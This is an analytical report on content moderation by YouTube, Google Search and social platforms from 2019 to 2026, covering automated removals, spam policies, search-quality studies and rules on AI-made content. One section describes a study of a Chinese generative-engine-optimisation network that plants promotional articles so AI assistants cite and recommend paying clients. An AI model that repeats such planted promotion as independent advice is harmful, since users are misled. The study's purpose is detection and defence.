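A group of LGBTQ creators sued Google and YouTube in August 2019. Federal magistrate judge Virginia DeMarchi ruled that the First Amendment does not bind private companies, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*. She also held that Section 230, the US law that shields online services from many lawsuits over moderation, barred the claims under California's discrimination law, Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube* reported.

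The last remaining claim was that YouTube had broken an implied duty of good faith in its contract with users. The creators conceded that YouTube had broad discretion to remove, restrict or demonetise videos, and the court dismissed the case for good in July 2023 without having to decide whether the software was biased. Goldman (2023), in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*, notes that YouTube's guidelines promised to treat everyone equally, but that YouTube had apparently added this promise in 2021, two years after the suit began.

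### When the reviewers went home

The audit covered months in which YouTube relied on software more than usual. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, YouTube announced that its reviewers would work less and that software would remove more videos without their review.

Normally, YouTube's software flags a possible violation and a person then decides. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers find no violation in millions of flagged videos every quarter. With far fewer reviewers during the pandemic, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what they had time to check or let the software act alone and wrongly remove some videos. It chose the second because it considered missed violations the greater danger. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

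YouTube also tried to limit the harm to creators from mistaken removals. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube issued a strike only if it was very confident that the video broke the rules, so most mistakes would not bring a channel closer to termination. It assigned extra staff to appeals.

The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) put second-quarter removals at slightly more than 11.4 million, nearly double the first-quarter number. YouTube's post described the increase as "more than double", so the first-quarter total below is approximate. The 2020 appeal numbers come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

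| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 1.9% | about 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 22% | 25% | 50% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, creators appealed about the same share of removals, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000. If the usual kinds of appeal kept succeeding at their usual rate, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. This is strong evidence that the software was making more mistakes than people and software had made together.

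The total number of mistakes is much less certain. It could be anywhere from about 161,000 (1.4% of removals) to about 5.7 million, depending on how typical the appealed removals were of the rest. The total is probably well below 5.7 million, but it could still be in the millions, since reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter.

Many of the additional removals came from the areas where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy. According to MyJoyOnline, child safety accounted for 33.5% of removals in the second quarter and the promotion of violence for 8.1%, together about 4.7 million videos. YouTube said that removals in these areas had more than tripled. If it meant the same categories, they accounted for at least 3.2 million of the additional removals, more than half the total. YouTube acknowledged that these included innocently posted dares and challenges that might endanger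 children.

### A natural experiment with several flaws

Platforms usually give software more power when they believe it has improved or when some form of abuse is increasing. Either could change the number of mistakes, so it is hard to tell what human reviewers had been contributing. In March 2020 YouTube abruptly lost most of its human review capacity for a reason unrelated to its software or its videos, while its rules stayed broadly the same. This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers can observe the result.

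However, as well as changing the number of reviewers, YouTube made its software quicker to remove videos in two areas by accepting lower accuracy there. Some of the additional mistakes therefore resulted from that choice, and software acting alone might have made fewer at a setting that required higher accuracy.

The pandemic also kept families at home and led to huge numbers of videos on new subjects, such as the virus itself. The share of uploads that broke the rules may have risen or fallen, and the software had been trained on few examples of the new material. There was no comparable group of videos that reviewers continued to check as before.

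Creators who received no strike also had less reason to contest a removal, so those who did appeal may have had unusually strong cases. That would raise the reversal rate even if the software made no more mistakes. The extra staff may have made more careful decisions as well.

YouTube also changed how it counted. In June 2020, it revised its appeals totals to exclude appeals against measures other than removal, such as age restrictions, and corrected its reinstatement figures for the end of 2019. The figures for the first quarter of 2020 include the last weeks of March, when the new approach had already begun. Removals had varied considerably before the pandemic. YouTube originally reported 9.8 million removals for the first quarter of 2018, but later found that it had mistakenly included some copyright removals.

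These problems make it hard to tell how much of the rise in the reversal rate came from the lack of human review. The conclusion that mistakes increased is better supported, because YouTube had predicted an increase and reinstated about four times as many videos as in the previous quarter.

Facebook also lost reviewers in those months. It acted on more hate speech but on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm, where it depended heavily on human judgement. It also could not always offer its usual appeals, so a fall in reversals would be weak evidence of accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used Facebook's August 2020 transparency report to criticise its approach, arguing that automated systems misunderstand the context of speech and need human supervision, and that users need a way to contest removals.

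Removal counts also don't measure the benefit YouTube hoped for. Its software may have caught many harmful videos that a reduced team of reviewers would never have reached, which may have made some viewers safer.

YouTube later brought human reviewers back, as YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators* reported. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that computers could not match people's understanding of cultural context and nuance. In the third quarter of 2023, YouTube reinstated 26,483 videos, about a sixth as many as in the second quarter of 2020. The returning reviewers could have measured the software's mistakes by checking a random sample of the videos it had removed in their absence.

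## Google's rules on unhelpful and mass-produced pages, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 Google began scoring whole sites again, as it had with Panda, to find those full of pages written mainly to attract search traffic. ChatGPT appeared three months later and made such pages much cheaper to produce. By March 2024 Google treated mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings as spam, whether people or machines wrote them.

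### The helpful-content system

Google (2022) announced the system with a list of warning signs for site owners. The signs included covering many topics in the hope that some would do well, using extensive automation, mostly summarising other people's work, and promising answers that did not exist, such as a film's release date when nobody had confirmed one.

Google used a machine-learning classifier to assess each site. If the classifier found a relatively large amount of unhelpful content, the whole site became less likely to rank well. The effect was stronger for sites with more unhelpful content. A good page on an affected site could still rank if other signals favoured it. Google said this was neither a manual action nor a spam penalty, so owners had nothing to appeal.

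The classifier ran continuously, so site owners did not have to wait for the next refresh, a delay that had made early versions of Panda so damaging to them. But it stopped penalising a site only after determining that the unhelpful content had not returned "in the long-term", which Google warned could take months.

The first version applied to searches in English, and a second extended the system to all languages in December 2022. A third version, with an "improved classifier", began on September 14, 2023. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that Google would not say what share of searches this version affected, only that the effect would be "meaningful". Google had published the share affected by Panda. The company also changed its description of the content it wanted from "written by people, for people" to "created for people", which left room for useful machine-written pages.

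Search consultant Marie Haynes wrote that if a site's traffic began to fall sharply between September 14 and 18, the classifier was very likely the cause. She had seen many such sites, and none had meaningfully recovered. Google did not reverse the update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2023 Helpful Content Completed Rolling Out* (2023).

In March 2024 Google merged the helpful-content system into its core ranking as part of a core update, a broad, announced change to its main ranking systems. The update took more than six weeks to complete. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explained that Google no longer used a single signal or system to identify helpful content. Google ranked mainly page by page but still used some site-wide signals. It now lists the helpful-content system as retired, along with Panda and Penguin.

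Search Engine Journal interpreted the merger as a general move from scoring sites to scoring pages. Marie Haynes (2024) was less convinced, because entire sites still appeared to be suppressed. The merger also made it harder for site owners to tell which system had demoted their sites and what would end the demotion. Google ran a separate spam update from March 5 to 20, and Haynes thought it was impossible to tell whether that update or the merger had caused a site's losses in those weeks.

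### Three kinds of spam

Google introduced three spam policies on the day the core update began.

| Policy | What it forbids | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed web address and using its old reputation to rank low-value pages | Casino pages on a former medical site |
| Site reputation abuse | Publishing third-party pages, with little or no oversight, to exploit the host site's ranking | Payday loan reviews on a trusted educational site |
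| Scaled content abuse | Making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users | Pages that pretend to answer popular searches |

The third rule replaced one against automatically generated content. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) said that it was no longer always clear whether content came purely from automation. Under the old wording, a spammer could have argued that a person had edited the machine's drafts, but that argument is irrelevant under the new rule. The new rule could also cover a content farm that employs only freelancers, if its pages offer users little value. A site that uses AI to write a few dozen useful guides does not break it.

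Google therefore doesn't need to detect AI writing to enforce the rule, which avoids one source of false positives. It still has to infer the pages' purpose from evidence such as how many pages a site has, how much they resemble one another and how little they add.

It can be difficult to tell whether a site mass-produced pages mainly to manipulate search rankings or to help users. A site might use software to create a page of bus times for each of 30,000 towns, hope that every page ranks well, and still be very useful to passengers. Google set no number of pages at which abuse begins, and its own advice encourages owners to optimise their pages for search. Google therefore has to rely largely on judging whether the pages have "little to no value", the same sort of quality judgement it had to make with Panda.

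Calling these pages spam increased the possible penalty, because Google may remove a spamming site from its results altogether. It also gave some owners more protection than they had under the helpful-content system, because they could contest a manual action.

Nieman Lab (2024) described the changes as a response to a wave of AI-generated spam and pointed out that spammers often make money through Google's own advertising tools. Google could therefore also have reduced the incentive to spam by withholding that income, but the three policies dealt only with search results.

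### What the 45% figure leaves out

Google predicted in March 2024 that its changes would reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%. In late April, after the core update had finished, it reported a 45% reduction. That figure includes the effect of work that began in 2022 as well as the March update.

Google said its forecast came from "our evaluations" but did not give the method or define low quality. Haynes suspects the figure comes from scores given by Google's quality raters, which is a plausible guess.

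To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which searches Google sampled and how it counted the results. A bad page affects more people if it ranks first rather than eighteenth, or if the search is popular rather than rare. The outsider would also need to know the starting level, because a 45% reduction could be a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%, which most people would never notice.

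A fair test could have raters judge saved search results from before and after the changes, in random order and without knowing which were which. Google would publish the raters' instructions and the margin of error.

Even this would not show whether Google had also demoted good pages. Suppose raters found 100 low-quality pages among 1,000 old results and 55 among 1,000 new ones. Google could also have replaced dozens of excellent pages with merely acceptable ones, and the reduction would still be 45%. To rule this out, Google would also have to report how many of the pages it demoted were good.

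### Product searches over a year

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product recommendations, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", although their data end before the March 2024 changes. For each search, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 until September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study.

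The researchers mainly looked at affiliate links, which earn a site a commission, usually when a reader follows them to a shop and buys something. These links give publishers a reason to care more about ranking well than about testing products, though a review that contains them can still be good. About 29% of the Startpage results contained affiliate links, compared with 2.35% of a large collection of web pages. Pages with more affiliate links tended to rank higher and to use simpler, more repetitive language.

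Bevendorff and colleagues called the effects of Google's updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived". Several spam sites vanished after the first helpful-content update and a product-review update in September 2022, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply. It fell again after updates in February and April 2023. But affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates, and some of the more persistent review sites disappeared only temporarily.

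Some of the gains lasted. Google's results seemed to contain somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning, but pages on all three search engines had become more repetitive in their language.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the helpful-content system. The first collection was on August 24, 2022, the day before the system launched, and the next was two months later, after the product-review update. The last was only five days into the rollout of the September 2023 version. Google also left no group of searches unchanged for comparison, so some of the movement may have come from publishers changing their pages. Because product recommendations are unusually attractive to spammers, the results may not apply to searches about history or medicine.

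The researchers' attempt to sort the most common sites by hand shows how hard such sites are to classify. They placed 45 sites from the Startpage results into categories, including 14 magazines, seven review farms, four spam sites and only one authentic review site. Two of the researchers classified the sites separately and agreed about 76% of the time across the search engines. Their disagreements included seven over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm and five over whether it was a review farm or spam. If two specialists disagree this often with time to study each site, a classifier trained on such judgements will make many contestable decisions.

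### A missing warning and a steady average

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of subjects in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They studied data voids, which are searches for which the available results are scarce, irrelevant or unreliable. They collected 1.4 million searches from links shared on social media and ran them on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during that period.

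They scored each page of results by averaging the quality ratings of the websites on it, using an existing set of 11,519 sites rated from 0 to 1. The overall average rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, although around two-thirds of the web pages that had appeared for a search no longer did after about five months.

This small improvement is compatible with Google's 45%, because even a large change in a small part of the results barely moves the average. If 4% of results came from sites with a score of 0.2 and the rest from sites with a score of 0.8, replacing 45% of the poor results with better ones would raise the average by about 0.011, almost exactly the change the researchers found.

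The study's own figures show more change among the worst results. The share of result pages with an average score of 0.5 or less fell by about a quarter, from 0.83% to 0.63%. This is a smaller reduction than Google's figure, but Google was counting from 2022 and measuring something else. The ratings measure the quality of a whole site, not whether a particular page is original or useful. Many sites have no rating, and a new site full of machine-written recipes would probably be one of them.

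The searches were also atypical because people had chosen to share them, sometimes many years earlier. The study is good evidence that the updates did little to change the average reputation of the sites Google showed for these searches, but it provides much less evidence about mass-produced pages.

It also found that Google's warning that some results might not be reliable had disappeared without an announcement. Google showed the warning on 301 of the searches in October 2023 and on none in September 2024, although many of the same searches still led to poor sites. Searches that had carried the warning in both earlier rounds had an average score of 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September. The researchers concluded that Google may have discontinued the warning, which it had always used sparingly. Google still describes such warnings in its guide to ranking.

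### Independent sites and the wait for recovery

HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, became the best-known of the independent sites that said Google's updates had hurt them. In 2024 its owners published accounts of losing most of their search traffic while product lists from big magazine brands ranked above their reviews. Data from Bevendorff and colleagues support part of the complaint, though the researchers did not study HouseFresh's case. Magazines were the most common kind of site to enter the top 30 for the first time, and the researchers thought that adding a low-quality review section to a respected publication was evidently "a successful and lucrative business model".

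A site-wide score may help explain this. A magazine with thousands of good articles can score well despite a weak review section, but a small specialist site has few other pages to offset those the classifier rates poorly. Google has never confirmed that this happened to HouseFresh.

In October 2024 Google invited a group of independent site owners to its headquarters. Participants said that its staff apologised and told them their content was not the problem, but could not promise that their traffic would return. If their accounts are accurate, Google was acknowledging false positives that it could not readily correct. The participants were a small, selected group, so their experience does not show how common such mistakes were.

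Haynes saw a wider range of sites. She described honest owners, including a friend with a recipe site, who were suffering and didn't know whether they could recover. She also thought that many affected sites had done well because they were good at pleasing search engines, and that searchers might prefer other pages. The sites she saw receive manual actions in March 2024 had generally been "really overdoing it", although some were decent sites with mediocre work. She sells advice to site owners, and owners with healthy traffic have less reason to seek it, so her cases probably overstate the damage.

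There is little evidence that sites demoted by the helpful-content system recovered. In spring 2024 Haynes believed that most badly affected sites might never recover. She knew of one promising case, a site that had removed many nearly empty pages from Google's index, but she wasn't sure that the system had caused its original decline. Some sites demoted by earlier core updates did improve in March 2024.

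Google's *Latest documentation updates* records that in December 2025 it added a note saying that a site could rise in search results after improving its content, without waiting for the next major core update. But Google has not published how many sites the helpful-content system demoted or how many of them regained their traffic by 2026. An outside count would need a list of sites from before September 2023, including those that have since closed, because a survey of surviving sites would make recovery look more common than it was.

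Google opened a feedback form after the March 2024 update and closed it at the end of May, but said only that the responses might help it improve its systems generally.

### Renting a good name

If a respected site ranks well partly because of site-wide signals, other publishers have a reason to put their pages on it. Google's Gary Illyes said in 2023 that some sites were renting out subdomains to third parties, typically without checking what the third parties published. HubPages had used subdomains in 2011 to separate good authors from bad ones, whereas these publishers were using them to attach weak pages to a strong site.

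Google said in 2019 that hosting other people's content did not break its guidelines. In September 2023 it advised sites to keep unsupervised third-party pages out of its index, and two months later Search Engine Roundtable reported that further changes were coming. Google introduced its site reputation rule in March 2024 and gave site owners until May 5 to comply. Haynes reported that Google began issuing manual actions the next evening, including to large news publishers with coupon sections.

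Google's rule can allow one coupon section and prohibit another that looks identical to readers, based only on who produced them. A newspaper may publish coupons if it gets them directly from shops and takes an active part in running the section. It breaks the rule if it leaves the work to an outside company that supplies the same coupons to many sites mainly to rank in search.

The two months' notice was unusually long. It gave honest publishers time to adjust, but it also gave others time to look for ways around the rule. In August 2026, after the European Commission opened an inquiry into the rule, Google changed how it enforces it in the European Economic Area.

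### Articles written for AI assistants

Publishers are now also trying to influence AI assistants, which search the web and combine what they find into a single answer. They change their content so that these assistants will use it, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also covered the AI-generated answers in its search engine.

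In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a commercial network that publishes promotional articles on three Chinese platforms. They first paid a GEO company to promote a firm that did not exist, which gave them two accounts known to have published paid articles. They extracted the names of other clients from those accounts' articles, searched the platforms for them, and repeated the process with the new accounts they found.

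An account counted as part of the network if it had posted recently and showed at least one sign of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. When one person checked a sample by hand, the method had precision and recall of about 92%. The researchers identified 3,755 accounts and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

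That last figure is uncertain because only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by their format, by software or by the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the classification 89% of the time.

The articles mostly advertised ordinary goods and services. Many ranked the products in a category and placed the client first. In the main group of accounts on the video platform Bilibili, these lists grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but the typical one on Bilibili had nine followers. They depended on search engines and assistants to find their articles.

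To see whether this worked, the researchers asked nine assistants ten questions, usually three times each, in October 2026. Nine of the questions were requests for recommendations in categories the network was targeting. They then traced the cited pages using three measures. The strict measure counted only pages by accounts in the network. The extended measure added likely copies on other sites, and the broad measure included any page that named the client, even genuine journalism.

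| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine assistants | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

Wenxin's high share came largely from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. Most of the others found the network mainly through copies on other websites. The range from 4.5% to 20% is wide because nobody can tell from a page alone whether a client paid for it.

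A second test covered 14 clients and eight assistants. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, the difference was not statistically significant. Clients with more articles did not appear more often. Tang and colleagues say in their summary that the work shows these articles are effective, but they later acknowledge that the evidence is weaker than that. Some clients are real brands that an assistant might have recommended without the articles.

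A controlled experiment would publish articles about some invented products and not others. A Chinese television programme came close to this in March 2026, when it showed that a GEO service could get major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. It did not show how reliably such services can do this.

The broadcast also showed how quickly the network could adapt. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles that ranked products fell from 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that asked a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall. In early September, one bicycle brand's campaign abruptly switched to other formats, mainly articles that criticised misleading rankings and then gave the brand's "real" position. Chinese regulators had just criticised GEO marketing,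 but the researchers could not establish that this caused the switch.

A rule against ranked lists would therefore have achieved little. The coordination was more persistent. Many accounts promoted the same client in the same weeks, and pairs of accounts copied titles between platforms, typically within about half an hour. Tang and colleagues advise platforms to look for these patterns across accounts, much as the study of counterfeit sellers recommended acting against whole campaigns. They also suggest that assistants treat articles from one network as a single source, so that a claim does not gain credibility just because fifty accounts repeat it.

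### Five spam updates in 2026

Google's automated spam detection runs constantly, and the company announces a spam update when it notably improves the system. *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026) lists the first four updates of 2026, and *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports the fifth.

| Update began | Time to complete |
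|---|---|
| March 24 | about 19.5 hours |
| June 24 | about 2 days |
| August 18 | about 3 days |
| September 24 | 13 days, 16 hours |
| December 8 | up to one or two weeks, according to different Google notices |

Google did not say which sites the September update had demoted or how many searches it had changed. It also declined to give Schwartz a percentage for the December update. The only evidence of impact in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) was site owners' reports and charts from companies that track rankings. These pointed to three bursts of change, but Schwartz could not rule out that Google had made other changes in the same two weeks.

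Since April 2026, a user's report can also lead Google to take manual action against a site. Google clarified this policy nine days after the change in response to feedback. User reports may help Google find spam that its software misses, but site owners can also use them against competitors, and the evidence on negative SEO suggests that some will try.

Site owners who lose traffic still find it hard to identify the cause. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a core update finished on November 24. The December spam update began two weeks later. In 2026 a spam update began every 65 days on average, but recovery can take many months.

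## Limits on AI-made posts and videos, 2025 and 2026

Google's rule against scaled content abuse applies to both human and machine writing. In 2025 and 2026, as AI-made pictures and videos filled social feeds, platforms acted against both mass production in general and AI material in particular. YouTube refused to pay channels for repetitive videos, however they were made. Snapchat stopped recommending videos made entirely by AI, and Meta limited the reach of realistic AI content that had no label.

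### YouTube's rule on "inauthentic content"

On July 15, 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content". The rule determined which channels could earn money through the Partner Program, not which videos could stay on the site. YouTube described the update as minor because mass-produced videos had never qualified for payment. The rule covered videos that appeared to be made from a template with little variation, and videos that were easy to reproduce in bulk. A channel could reuse the same introduction if the average viewer could clearly tell that the rest of each video was different.

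The timing suggested that AI was the target, but Casey Fiesler, who studies technology policy at the University of Colorado, told NPR (2025) that nothing in the change explicitly suggested this. In a statement quoted in AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content*, YouTube said it welcomed AI tools that "enhance storytelling" and that channels using AI could still earn money. By June 2026, YouTube's examples of unacceptable content included AI videos made from generic templates, but only if the creator added no original insight or perspective.

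YouTube applies the rule to whole channels, so a run of templated videos can end payment for every video on the channel. Because reviewers cannot watch every video, they may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and descriptions. This is a sensible way to see how a channel earns its money, but it could be unfair to a creator whose careful work is less popular than a repetitive series on the same channel.

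### Sixteen channels and a survey

YouTube's best-known action against AI slop came in January 2026. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

*Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) attributes the terminations to the inauthentic-content rule. That is a little odd, because the rule is about payment. YouTube's policies let it terminate a channel in exceptional circumstances to protect the platform or its users, and these channels may also have broken other rules. Without YouTube's reason for each termination, outsiders can't tell whether it closed the channels for low quality or for something more serious, such as deception.

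Sixteen channels is also a tiny number for a site that, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), receives more than 20 million videos a day. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, looked at the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed a new account. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports that 21% were AI-generated and another 33% were what Kapwing called "brainrot", meaning low-quality, compulsive material. Kapwing also estimated that individual slop channels were earning more than $4 million a year.

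The result comes from one account with no viewing history, so it may not resemble what most people see. But the method is good. Unlike a count of terminated channels, repeating it with many accounts before and after a crackdown would show whether viewers were seeing less of this material.

YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Google's engineers had similarly used raters' opinions to define low quality for Panda. YouTube would learn directly from viewers whether they found a video worthless, but some will probably give a bad rating to a human-made video they dislike or mistake for AI. Constantin reports concerns about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models. The ratings could help software recognise slop, but they could also help a video generator make slop that fewer people recognise.

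### The July 2026 clarification

In July 2026, YouTube replaced its single category of inauthentic content with three. Matt Halprin, its head of trust and safety, said the old term had not been much use to creators trying to understand the rules. YouTube's help page gives examples of each new category.

The first category is generic or repetitive content, such as videos that repeat the same characters, situation and outcome. The second is "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, which includes repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress and unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock people. The third is AI personas presented as human experts on sensitive topics, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies or an AI podcast host giving investment tips.

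Halprin said that none of this was new policy, and a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter the same. YouTube may have been applying these standards all along, but the previous version of the page did not mention AI personas, so creators could not have learned all of the standards from it. The description of acceptable work also changed. It used to depend on whether an average viewer could tell a channel's videos apart, and it now also depends on whether each video delivers "creative, educational, or other value". Reviewers may well disagree about whether a video has value, though they will usually agree on whether videos differ.

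The first two categories apply with or without AI. Halprin said, according to Search Engine Journal, that a channel with too much off-putting content can lose its income even if it uses no AI. Only the third category depends on AI, and it does not cover a human who pretends to be a doctor, though other rules may. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube has since gone further with music and now denies payment for AI-generated tracks.

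Creators who lose their place in the Partner Program have 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days. Halprin said decisions do not depend on how often viewers or YouTube's software have flagged a channel's videos. If so, rivals cannot get a channel demonetised just by reporting it repeatedly.

### Creators who stay off camera

Many YouTube creators never appear in their own videos, some for privacy or as a matter of style. They may narrate over drawings or old photographs instead. Constantin reports complaints that YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts who appear on screen, and that legitimate "faceless" channels have suffered even though people make all their content. TechNews' *YouTube 加強審核 AI 垃圾內容，不露臉創作者慘遭池魚之殃* (2026), an article from Taiwan, makes much the same claim. Both articles appear to follow a report in Digital Trends, so they are not independent evidence.

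The complaint is plausible because narration over stock pictures is easy to automate, and a classifier trained on slop could learn to flag the format itself. These creators also face a separate YouTube policy on reused material, under which a channel can lose all its income if reviewers cannot clearly tell that the creator made the content. YouTube's examples of acceptable videos include ones that mainly feature the person who uploaded them. Creators who stay off camera have to show authorship in another way, such as by explaining what they added to borrowed footage.

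None of this shows how often YouTube has penalised such creators by mistake. The creators can see that their views have fallen, but not why. AI channels may have flooded the same subjects with competing videos, or viewers may have grown suspicious of anonymous narrators. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many channels YouTube judged, and a handful of complaints does not show that.

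YouTube could estimate such a rate by randomly sampling off-camera channels that had lost income or reach and checking how many were human-made. An outsider could compare on-camera and off-camera channels on the same subjects, but would need to know when YouTube had changed its recommendations.

### Exclusions, buttons and labels

Other platforms had less extensive policies on AI content in the spring of 2025. Of the 40 that Gao and colleagues examined, 18 asked users to disclose AI content or labelled it themselves. Six limited payment for it, and only five restricted AI posts that broke no other rule. By August 2026, almost every platform was considering restrictions, according to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

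| Platform | What the measure covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (payment) | Channels with repetitive or off-putting videos, or AI "experts" on sensitive topics | The channel loses its income |
| YouTube (labels) | Realistic video that AI made or significantly altered | Viewers see a label |
| Snapchat | Videos made entirely by AI | Snapchat does not recommend them in Spotlight, its short-video feed |
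| LinkedIn | Anything a user considers AI slop | The user can report it |
| Pinterest | AI-generated content | Users can choose to see less of it |
| TikTok | Realistic AI images, video and sound | The content must carry a label |
| Meta | Realistic AI images, video and sound without a label | Meta stops recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins a review |

Snapchat's measure, introduced at the start of August 2026, is the strictest towards AI itself. A video that Snapchat wrongly classifies as AI-made loses its chance of reaching strangers through Spotlight, however good it is. Videos that a person has edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools still qualify. The rule depends on where editing ends and full generation begins, and a slop producer could try to make a generated video count as an edited one by adding a few seconds of real footage.

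Since July 30, LinkedIn users have been able to report a post with the words "seems like AI slop". This requires no detector, but each report records only one reader's opinion, and people may also report a colleague who wrote a stiff post without AI. Pinterest limits the harm from mistakes by letting users choose to see less AI content. If its software mistakes a photograph for an AI image, only users who have made that choice are likely not to see the photograph.

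TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated people and scenes, but exempts captions, hashtags and scripts written with AI help. Reddit has no platform-wide policy on AI-generated content and leaves the decision to the volunteers who run each forum.

Gupta's conclusion that the platforms have all arrived at one rule, "no human, no reach", poorly describes a group that includes TikTok's labels and Reddit's volunteers. The article's main source, Donatas Smailys, runs a marketplace that connects brands with human creators. He advises brands to put a real person on camera, which goes well beyond what most of these rules require.

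### Meta makes reach depend on a label

Meta had already learned that a label can mislead people even when the software behind it works. In 2024, it labeled posts "Made with AI" partly because of information that other companies' editing tools had stored in the files. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that several Photoshop tools could trigger the label even when AI had left at least 99% of a picture untouched. Photographers objected, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Two months later, Meta announced a gentler version for real photographs edited with an AI feature, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

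In such cases the platform correctly detected that the photographer had used an AI tool. Its mistake was to label retouched and invented photographs with the same words, so better detection alone would not have helped these photographers.

Meta toughened its penalties for unlabeled AI content in 2026. On its help page, it had required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images, and had warned only that there "may be penalties" for omitting them. In May it introduced an Instagram label for AI creators and said the label would not affect their reach. Around the start of September, Instagram told accounts built around an AI-generated person to label their profiles or stop being recommended, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

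On December 2, Meta extended this approach to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook and expanded it to cover photorealistic images. When Meta detects realistic AI content without the required label, it can stop recommending the post, so perhaps only the account's existing followers see it. An account that repeatedly breaks the rule may lose recommendations altogether. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) adds that creators may get a warning before they post, and that a label does not itself reduce reach. Meta exempts minimal edits and obviously unreal content.

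Meta acknowledges that "our systems may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). When it limits a post, it notifies the creator, who can then add the AI label or ask for a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). This is much better than the silent demotions of earlier years, when publishers had to guess what had happened.

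However, the choice gives people a reason to label real images as AI content. Suppose Meta wrongly flags a genuine photograph of a storm. The photographer can request a review and wait while the news gets old, or falsely label the picture as AI content and become eligible for recommendation again. Some people will probably choose the label. Viewers would then disbelieve a real photograph, and Meta's figures on reviews would not include the mistake.

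The rule also does little about quality or volume. A publisher can post a hundred low-quality AI videos a day without breaking it, as long as the realistic ones are labeled. The rule may still reduce deception, which was Meta's stated aim. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it well, because her publication has repeatedly found realistic AI videos of abuse that Meta had failed to remove.

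### Origin, volume and quality

People who complain about AI slop may be objecting to how someone made a post, how many similar posts there are, or how bad the post is. A rule can test for any of these, but each test requires different evidence and leads to different mistakes.

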